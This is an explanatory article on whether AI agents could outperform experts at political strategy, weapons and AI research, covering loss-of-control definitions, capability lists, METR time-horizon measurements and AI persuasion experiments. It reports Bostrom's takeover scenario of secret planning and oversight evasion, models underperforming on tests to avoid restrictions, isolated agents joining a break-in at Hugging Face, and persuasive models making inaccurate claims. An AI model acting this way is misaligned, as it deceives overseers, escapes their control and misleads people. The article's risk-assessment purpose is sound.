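# Could AI agents surpass human experts in political strategy, weapons design and self-improvement?

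## The claim, its origin and its terms

A general-purpose AI agent is an AI system that can plan, use tools and pursue goals across many kinds of task with little human supervision. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can write files, act on websites, delegate parts of its work to other agents and change its plan when a step fails. Some researchers think future agents could outperform human experts in the skills that matter most for keeping AI under human control, including political strategy, weapons design and the improvement of AI itself. Others think agents that capable are far off or will never exist.

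The worry behind the claim is loss of control. The usual definitions come from a series of scientific reviews, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that governments set up at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) described a society that can no longer meaningfully constrain AI agents even once they are clearly causing harm. The definition in the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), required "no clear path to regaining control". The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) tightened this to AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either impossible or extremely costly.

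*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition of loss of control. Under this definition, control fails as soon as developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, which could happen without lasting damage. The claim about experts mainly concerns severe, lasting loss of control of the kind the reviews call active, where AI systems work against human oversight. In the passive kind, people hand over decisions until nobody can follow them any more. This requires trust and competitive pressure, but the AI need not be better than any expert.

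### From Turing to Bostrom

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long and at some stage to take control, according to a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012). The quoted passage gives no mechanism, but Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, supplied one in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He disputed the assumption that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put into it, citing a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, though chess programs of the time still played like fair amateurs.

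Wiener mainly argued that a machine could escape its operators' control without being cleverer than they were, if it acted faster than they could understand what it was doing. They would then learn too late when to switch it off. He also thought it quite likely that militaries would use learning machines to decide when to launch in a nuclear war. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the game's scoring differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that the country would not survive.

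In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design better ones and start what Good called an intelligence explosion. According to Gizmodo, people who quote the paper usually leave out its opening sentence, where Good claims that human survival depends on building the machine early, and his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good (1962) had already wanted there to be eventually only one such machine, under the United Nations.

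All three writers treated machine superiority as more or less a single thing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took it apart in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes six "cognitive superpowers". A reading-group summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, gives the use of each to an AI that wants to take over:

- intelligence amplification, to raise its own intelligence;
- strategizing, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition;
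- social manipulation, to win support and escape human control;
- hacking, to steal hardware, money and infrastructure;
- technology research, to create military force and surveillance;
- economic productivity, to pay for the rest.

Bostrom's takeover scenario puts these abilities in order. Researchers first build an AI that helps to improve itself. It then becomes the main force in its own improvement and acquires whichever superpowers it lacked. It plans in secret while appearing friendly, and finally acts openly. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a matching gain in power. Bostrom had pointed to the small increase in brain size that gave humans mastery over other animals, but Davis replied that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect, and that a supercomputer might have no more mastery over people than elephants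 have over mice. The objection is fair, and it is a reason to examine each ability separately instead of inferring it from general intelligence.

### The lists of dangerous capabilities

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) turned this kind of list into something developers could test. Its 21 authors, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes, named nine dangerous capabilities, three of which correspond to the claim. Political strategy is the social modelling and planning needed to gain and use political influence among many parties, and a high score in forecasting competitions on world affairs would be one sign of it. Weapons acquisition covers acquiring existing weapons, helping to build new ones, and making scientific discoveries that allow novel weapons. AI development covers building new AI systems, adapting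 existing ones for dangerous tasks, and making AI developers much more productive.

These definitions are easier to meet than the claim, which requires AI to surpass human experts. A model that gives a novice workable instructions for a biological weapon has the weapons capability, even if every specialist in the field knows more than it does. Shevlane and colleagues were concerned with both misuse and AI systems that escape control, and they measured danger by the possible harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths, rather than by whether the model beats an expert.

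The list spread quickly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes its use in proposals for an AI treaty and notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI report testing for some of the items on it. TakeoverBench, a public tracker of test scores, still uses the list's headings, but with a forecasting benchmark in place of political strategy. Forecasting is a weak substitute because a good forecaster may be unable to build a coalition.

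The international reviews drew up lists of their own, specifically for loss of control. The table compares them with the 2023 list.

| Capability | Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | Bengio, May 2024 | Bengio, January 2025 | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political strategy | yes | no | no | no |
| Persuasion | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weapons | yes | only as a way of doing harm | only within "general R&D" | no |
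| AI development | yes | yes | yes | outside the list |
| Offensive hacking | yes | yes | yes | outside the list |
| Planning and acting alone | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Self-replication | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Deception | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Situational awareness (knowing, for example, that a test is under way) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Theory of mind (inferring what people believe and want) | in part, under political strategy | no | yes | yes |
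| Evading oversight | in part, under self-proliferation | no | yes, as "scheming" | yes |

Between January 2025 and February 2026 the list shrank from ten items to seven. It dropped AI development, offensive cyber capabilities and general research and development, and "oversight evasion" largely replaced "scheming". The older entry described finding ways to reach goals by evading oversight, while the newer one describes behaviour that actually circumvents or disables monitoring. Bengio and colleagues presented the list as a selection, so an omission does not mean that a capability is unimportant. In the surrounding text they still wrote that automating AI research could speed up loss of control and that offensive abilities could deter people from regaining control.

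Political strategy is in none of the three. The closest items are persuasion and theory of mind, which are components of it. Another paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), names deception, persuasion, hacking and collusion. There is no agreed list, and Bengio wrote in 2025 that experts do not know which combinations of abilities, if any, would be enough.

### Why these three

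The case for singling out political strategy, weapons and AI development is that each could undermine the people trying to keep control of AI. Company boards, regulators, courts and governments decide whether to restrict an AI system or switch it off. An agent with great political skill could influence those decisions directly by finding allies and dividing opponents. Weapons would let the agent, or whoever directs it, threaten anyone who tried to intervene. AI development is different because it can produce the other abilities. An agent that is poor at persuasion but excellent at AI research might build a successor that persuades well.

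A gap in one skill is therefore weaker protection than it looks. Shevlane and colleagues noted that a user can supply a missing capability, or that a model can outsource it to hired workers or other AI systems. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an online forum post, gives the example of an AI that cannot physically solve a Rubik's cube and pays or persuades someone who can. However, hiring people also helps the defenders, because anyone the agent hires may notice what is going on and report it.

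### Capability, propensity and access

A control-undermining capability is an ability that could help an AI system defeat human oversight. A system can have such an ability without using it. Propensity is the tendency to use it against people's intentions, either because someone instructed the system to or because training gave it goals nobody wanted. In 2025 Bengio treated these as the two main risk factors. The 2026 edition added a third, the deployment environment, which covers how critical the systems the agent touches are, what it has access to (the internet, cloud computing, other software), and what it is permitted to do, such as run code or move money. The same model poses a different risk as a customer-service chatbot than as an administrator of a cloud computing platform.

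The factors also interact. Better monitoring raises the ability an agent would need to get past it, so there is no fixed threshold of capability. As a precaution, Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its goals are wrong.

Test results need careful interpretation for the same reason. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports a rule of thumb from the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is not the same as helping a novice build a weapon. The second part of the rule holds up well, but the first has become weaker. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored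 lower than usual after being told that a high score would bring restrictions, so a failed test is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could.

### Better than which expert?

The meaning of "outperforms human experts" depends on which experts are the comparison. One baseline is the typical expert, a competent professional in the field. The UK government's AI Security Institute used roughly this baseline in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which found that models now do better than PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Good used a higher standard, the best expert alive. An expert team with its tools and institutions is harder still to beat. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* uses this standard, comparing AI with the best groups of humans taking strategic action in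 the real world, where the relevant skills are those of leading chief executives, military officers and statesmen. Bostrom went further, counting an ability as "super" only if it substantially exceeded that of the rest of civilisation combined.

Common definitions of artificial general intelligence do not require a system to surpass human experts in any particular field. An overview by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes the definition in OpenAI's charter, which refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet that description and still be worse at diplomacy than a good diplomat.

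Whether OpenAI's model o3 surpassed human experts depends on which experts it is compared with. The company published early results in December 2024, and Bengio summarized them in a note added to the 2025 edition, saying that o3 beat many human experts, but not all, on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. On those tests it probably surpassed the typical expert, but not the best. There was no public information about how it performed on open-ended problems, so it could not be compared with a team of experts working on one.

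For loss of control, the team is usually the right comparison, because the people who would resist a rogue agent have colleagues, budgets, legal powers and AI systems of their own. The typical expert matters more for misuse, where the danger is that someone with no training gets a specialist's help. Readers of the forum post objected that if people keep adopting better AI tools, the team baseline will keep rising and perhaps no agent will ever surpass it. The author granted that this could happen, but expected AI systems to be able to copy most of the new methods too.

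Speed and cost also matter when comparing agents with experts, but test scores usually omit them. Wiener's argument applies even to an agent that is only as good as its overseers, if it is much faster. Bengio observed that o3 owed part of its gains to using more computing power on each problem, which makes a model more expensive to run, while the Chinese company DeepSeek was already lowering such costs. An agent that matches a specialist can run in thousands of copies if it costs a few dollars, but not if each answer costs a fortune.

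### How old the judgements are

All three reviews judged the AI of their day harmless in this respect. The May 2024 review described the relevant abilities as "currently limited". The 2025 edition, whose writing ended on 5 December 2024, found that existing systems could not undermine human control, though OpenAI's o1 had rudimentary forms of several of the abilities. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues considered long autonomous operation not yet feasible. They reported that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and that the length of task agents can manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that trend continued, the length would grow by a factor of about 2.7 in the ten months to December 2026.

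Much of the year's progress came after that report. In September, Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) described models doing some military and intelligence tasks that had historically required a small number of highly trained people. The February judgement is therefore good evidence about early 2026 but not about the end of the year.

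A recent paper can also rely on evidence about older systems. Uuk and colleagues published in October 2026, but the 19 studies they assessed cover systems available up to mid-2025, which they place a generation behind the frontier. They rated both loss of control and persuasion "weakly plausible", a grade for the strength and direction of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. They rated autonomous replication "speculative" because the only two studies of it had opposing results.

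## Carrying out long tasks without supervision

Undermining human control, whether by persuasion, hacking or research, would take many steps. An agent that loses track of its task after an hour could do little with its other skills, however good. Researchers have also measured the ability to carry out long tasks more thoroughly than most of the other abilities on the lists.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software, usually called a harness, runs it in a loop, passing its output to other programs and feeding the results back. Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why a company's website has become slow and fix it.

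1. The harness gives the model the goal, a description of the tools it may use and any limits on their use.
2. The model writes a plan, for example to check the server's logs, then the database, then the latest changes to the code.
3. It writes a tool call, which is a command in a fixed format, such as a request to open a log file. The harness runs the command.
4. The harness adds the result, called an observation, to the text that the model reads next. The log might show that one database query takes nine seconds.
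5. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job the agent saves notes in a file or database and rereads them later. These notes serve as its memory.
6. If a repair fails, the error message comes back as another observation, and the model corrects its plan.
7. The model can also delegate by writing instructions for another agent, which runs a loop of its own and returns a result.

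The loop repeats until the model signals that the job is finished or the harness stops it. A developer can make the harness wait for a person's approval before running certain commands, but the loop doesn't require this.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR introduced its measure of this ability and observed that agents often had the skills and knowledge for each step but struggled mainly to string many steps together. The length of a task is therefore a natural measure of how hard it is for an agent.

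### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR pays people with the relevant expertise to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. In March 2025 the best models almost always succeeded at tasks that took people less than four minutes, and rarely at tasks that took more than about four hours. METR summarises each model's results by fitting a curve:

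p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half for any b, so h is called the 50% time horizon. The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of t. With b = 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success.

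Rearranging the formula gives the longest task that a model with horizon h completes at a chosen success rate p: t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/b). With a horizon of 16 hours and b = 1, that is 4 hours at 80% reliability, about 1 hour 47 minutes at 90%, and just under 10 minutes at 99%. The 99% figure also depends heavily on b. It would be about an hour and a half with b = 2, and six seconds with b = 0.5. So a model with a horizon of two working days can still be too unreliable to leave alone on a 15-minute task if a single failure would be expensive.

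Bengio and colleagues said in early 2026 that AI agents could reliably do half-hour tasks. In the same months, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about five hours. The same relationship explains how both can be right, because with b = 1, a five-hour horizon means 91% success on half-hour tasks.

A horizon of 16 hours refers to how long a typical expert would need for the task. The agent itself may finish in twenty minutes or run for days. The horizon also doesn't compare the agent with the best experts.

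### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025.

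Progress has been faster than at least one well-informed forecaster expected. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours, the length of a working week. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed, but in March, when Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, she concluded that her forecasts for software had been much too conservative.

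The open-ended tasks went less well. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below" it for models a year earlier. The two findings on evaluation design are a little hard to reconcile, unless a design could pass the bar and still not be something METR would use. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, including at Anthropic, where AI may already have doubled the pace of progress, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

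The difference probably comes from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

The newest models are hard to measure, partly because long tasks are expensive to time. METR would have to pay several specialists to spend a week each on the same problem, so most of the human times in the new set are estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* acknowledged that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. When a model passes nearly all of them, there are too few failures to show where its limit lies, so the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Tasks that require judgement are also a problem, because people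 have to score them and METR has only a few.

METR's estimate of the doubling time seems more robust than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, which METR had treated as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

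*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to question an assumption in METR's formula, that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In the data, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes the progress models made between 2 and 30 minutes look larger than it was, but it does not explain away the recent growth, which took place well above that range.

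### Real jobs

METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score most of them. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) instead tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. The agents received the same briefs and files as the freelancers, and people compared the results. A project counts as a success if the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. As of October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

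Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Progress has been very fast on a test that had looked almost out of reach, but at 41.3% the best agent still falls short of an ordinary freelancer on most projects.

These scores are lower than the time horizons would suggest. The median project in the index took the freelancer about eleven and a half hours. If GPT-6 Astra had a 40-hour horizon on this kind of work, with b = 1, it would succeed at 78% of projects of that length, nearly four times its actual score. Length is only one thing that makes a job difficult. A client's brief also leaves much unstated, and an architectural drawing has no automatic test that the agent could use to find errors such as a staircase that leads nowhere.

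OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks assigned by its own employees than on the tasks in METR's original set, which are easier to check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks at the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the longest real internal tasks that models complete with 80% success. The limit was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. Naam also found that OpenAI's limit grew much more slowly from June to October than those estimates predicted.

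Naam's ratios deserve some caution because he did not compare the same tasks. The METR figures in his comparison are extrapolated from models' scores on a general capability index, and companies may give agents the messiest parts of their work. But the method alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The gap matters a good deal for loss of control, because an agent working against human oversight would face people who change their behaviour in response, and few of its moves could be checked automatically.

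### Whether errors compound

In lectures from 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a general reason to doubt that language models could handle long tasks at all. A language model produces its output piece by piece. If each piece has probability e of making the answer wrong, and the model can't recover from an error, the probability that all n pieces are right is (1 − e)^n. With a 99% success rate per piece, that probability is 37% for 100 pieces and less than 1% for 500. LeCun concluded that the problem was not fixable without a major redesign.

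The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors occur independently at a constant rate and that none can be repaired. The agent loop exists largely to let agents repair their errors. If an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but notices and corrects nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Correcting 99 out of 100 raises it to 99%. A modest improvement in noticing mistakes can therefore extend horizons quickly, since cutting uncorrected errors to a tenth makes the manageable task ten times longer.

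The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) found in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* that the constant-rate model fit METR's early data fairly well, as if each additional minute a task would take a human carried the same risk of failure. This supports LeCun's description but not his conclusion, because the failure rate has kept falling as models improve. The table compares a constant failure rate with METR's curve for a model with a 16-hour horizon and b = 1.

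| Time a skilled person needs | Success on METR's curve | Success at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 99% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 84% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 29% | 18% |
| 160 hours | 9% | 0.1% |

The two are hard to tell apart on tasks up to the horizon, but they differ enormously on a month's work. Finding out which is closer to the truth would require many long tasks with reliable measurements of how long they take humans, and METR has few of those.

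The best evidence that AI agents can correct their errors before they compound comes from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof runs to 129 pages. Formalising it means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard started a community project in 2024 to do this over several years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced in September that its model Claude had done it in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. The finished proof passed the computer's check, whereas even one uncorrected error in every 100,000 lines would have left about 130 errors in a text of that length.

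Lean made this possible by rejecting each faulty step as soon as an agent submitted it, so the agent only had to try again. In few other tasks are mistakes so easy to catch and correct. No program reports that an agent has misunderstood its goal, and an agent cannot take back an email or restore data that nobody backed up. Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems in early 2026 were still bad at recovering from basic errors in longer workflows. LeCun's argument is still a good guide to where language models will go wrong, which is in work where mistakes stay hidden or cannot be undone, but it does not prove that long tasks are impossible for them.

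### Teams and copies

Dozens of agents produced the Fermat proof under one researcher's direction. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. A platform called Prove2Me solved this by linking each statement to the smaller statements that agents had split it into, so any agent could look up which pieces were ready for work. It also kept each proof in a separate file, so many agents could work without overwriting one another's work.

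*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later experiment in which Anthropic removed both the platform and the researcher. It gave 1,000 agents a list of 60 statements ending with the theorem, a one-sentence sketch of the route, 47 lemmas that the September project had already proved, and ordinary tools, including a shared database where they could claim tasks and leave notes. One agent led and 999 helped. They finished in 28.7 hours, generated a third as much text, and wrote a proof one-seventh as long as the original. Together they did the equivalent of more than three years of continuous work by one agent, and no person steered them.

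This is delegation under favourable conditions, with a clear hierarchy and a task that is easy to divide. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a definite request and a definite answer, but have difficulty when they must deal with each other as long-lived equals with their own goals. Agents can nevertheless coordinate without permission. METR's investigation in August 2026 found that hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had joined in a break-in the previous month at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

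Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that a large team of AI systems could be dangerous even if none of them was cleverer than an ordinary professional. Training an advanced model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that has just trained a system as capable as a person already owns enough hardware to run a great many copies. Karnofsky estimated several hundred million, each for about a year. If those copies worked together against people, they could pose the kind of danger that a hostile country does. On this view, surpassing the best human experts is too high a threshold for judging whether AI is dangerous.

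The exact number of copies depends on dated assumptions, since models that use more computing power on each problem leave less for running additional copies. But the argument would still hold with a much smaller number, because a few hundred thousand competent agents working day and night would outnumber the staff of any institution trying to contain them.

A more serious difficulty is that copies of a model are not independent of one another. Suppose that a model succeeds at 9% of month-long tasks, the rate METR's curve gives for a 16-hour horizon. If each attempt were independent, 30 copies would have a 94% chance of at least one success. However, a 9% average may also mean that the model always solves a few of these tasks and never solves the rest, in which case the thirtieth copy would fail on the same tasks as the first. Even when one copy does succeed, a person or a program has to identify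 it. The proof checker Lean can do this for a proof, but there is no such test for a political strategy, and a thousand copies with the same blind spot may simply agree with each other.

Using many agents helps most with work that can be divided into parts and is easy to check, such as formal proofs and much of programming. In such work, a team of agents can already do in a day what human specialists had expected to take years. Adding agents helps least where success depends on a single good judgement, because an agent still needs better judgement than the best expert to surpass them.

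## Changing people's political views and votes

Researchers have measured persuasion better than any other part of political strategy. In most experiments on political persuasion, a model talks with one person for about ten minutes, so errors have much less time to compound than in a long software project. The other parts, such as building coalitions, choosing when to act and bargaining with rivals, need separate tests.

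### How a persuasive conversation works

Suppose a campaign uses a model to persuade a woman, by text, that the US federal minimum wage should rise from $7.25 to $15 an hour. When asked why she disagrees, she says her brother runs a diner and would have to lay people off. The model can then focus on that objection and leave out the arguments about fairness that it might have used on someone else. It acknowledges that small restaurants have thin margins, then presents evidence about restaurant jobs in states that have already raised their own minimum wage. If she objects that those states are richer than hers, it responds with figures from poorer ones. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, this calm style of acknowledging people's concerns and relying on evidence works better for chatbots than stirring up anger or telling stories.

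Talking with an AI model can change people's views considerably more than reading a message it wrote. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. On average, the conversations moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side. Talking with GPT-4.5 moved them 52% further than reading a 200-word message it had written.

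Advance information about the person matters much less. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party, but this increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average.

The main evidence for the opposite view came from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a study of 600 short debates. Each of the 900 participants argued an assigned side against either GPT-4 or another participant, and some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. With this information, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than an ordinary human opponent of bringing participants closer to its side. This is equivalent to the paper's headline figure that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. Without the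 information, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over people.

The original paper concluded that the personal details made the difference. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that conclusion in an *Author Correction*, because they had made a calculation error and the gap between GPT-4 with and without the details was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear benefit from tailoring messages to the recipient. A likely reason is that people can state their views in reply to a model's questions, so guessing those views from their age or party adds little.

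### Training, prompts and accuracy

Developers can make a model more persuasive without making it larger. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, using ten times more computing power for a model's initial training made the model about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points, although they were probably the same size. The difference came from post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant.

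The researchers also post-trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations whose effect on opinion they knew to train a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change the other person's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Many models of that size can run on a laptop, so safeguards at the large AI companies cannot fully prevent access to this ability. By contrast, training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no clear difference.

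A model's persuasiveness also depends on its instructions. Of eight persuasion strategies, supplying facts and evidence worked best. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques that campaigners and psychologists think well of did worse than this basic prompt: moral reframing, which restates a case in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

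The more persuasive models also made less accurate claims. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the instruction to use facts reduced accuracy from 78% to 62% in the newer GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% in GPT-4.5 in one experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move people 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

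False claims do not seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A more plausible explanation is that a model told to produce a great many facts runs out of solid ones and uses weaker ones.

### Which people the models beat

An experiment that compares a model only with a control group can show that the model persuades people, but not that it does so better than a human would. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) has this limitation. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and ran a fourth experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics. The US election sample had more than 2,300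 people. The effects on candidate preference were larger than those typical of video adverts, but political adverts have small effects. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also used a weak comparison, a video of 30 to 60 seconds in which a human advocate makes the case.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz while a persuader tried to talk them into a particular answer. Human persuaders earned a bonus for succeeding, which made the comparison fairer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did better. DeepSeek v3 had no clear overall lead over the humans. The questions were mostly trivia, optical illusions and forecasts, in which people have less at stake than in their political views.

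The hardest test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026). They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. They also recruited 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers, and 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The AI models were more persuasive than every group. In the first two of the four studies, the researchers also estimated the individual effects of 275 human persuaders, and none exceeded the models' average.

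| Experiment | Human baseline | Result | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Ordinary participants | GPT-4 ahead only when it had personal details | Measured only right after the debate |
| Liu and colleagues | Ordinary people with a bonus for success | Quiz takers followed Claude on 68% of questions and people on 60% | Claude's lead shrank by about one point with each question |
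| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | None, only a control group | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect left after a month |
| Lin and colleagues | None, apart from published effects of video adverts | Larger than typical adverts | About a third left after more than a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Elite debaters and professional canvassers | Models ahead by 4.6 points over debaters and 5.9 over canvassers | After 5 to 10 months, 1.9 points left for models and 0.4 for people |

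Forty-three of the debaters returned for a second round and spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This reduced the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1. The debaters had taken 95 seconds to write 54 words per reply, while the models wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

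The models' advantage therefore seems to come mostly from making more arguments, not from understanding people better. Inaccurate claims persuaded listeners about as well as accurate ones, and listeners' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. Some models in this study were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, so developers can probably limit the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy.

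The result is solid for text conversations between strangers, where AI now surpasses some of the best persuaders anyone could recruit. It may not hold for speech. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute (54 words in 95 seconds), and the researchers had disabled copying and pasting. A canvasser speaking at an ordinary 150 words a minute would say more than 200 words in 95 seconds. The study also did not include politicians, negotiators, experienced salespeople, or friends the listener already trusts.

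### From a conversation to an election

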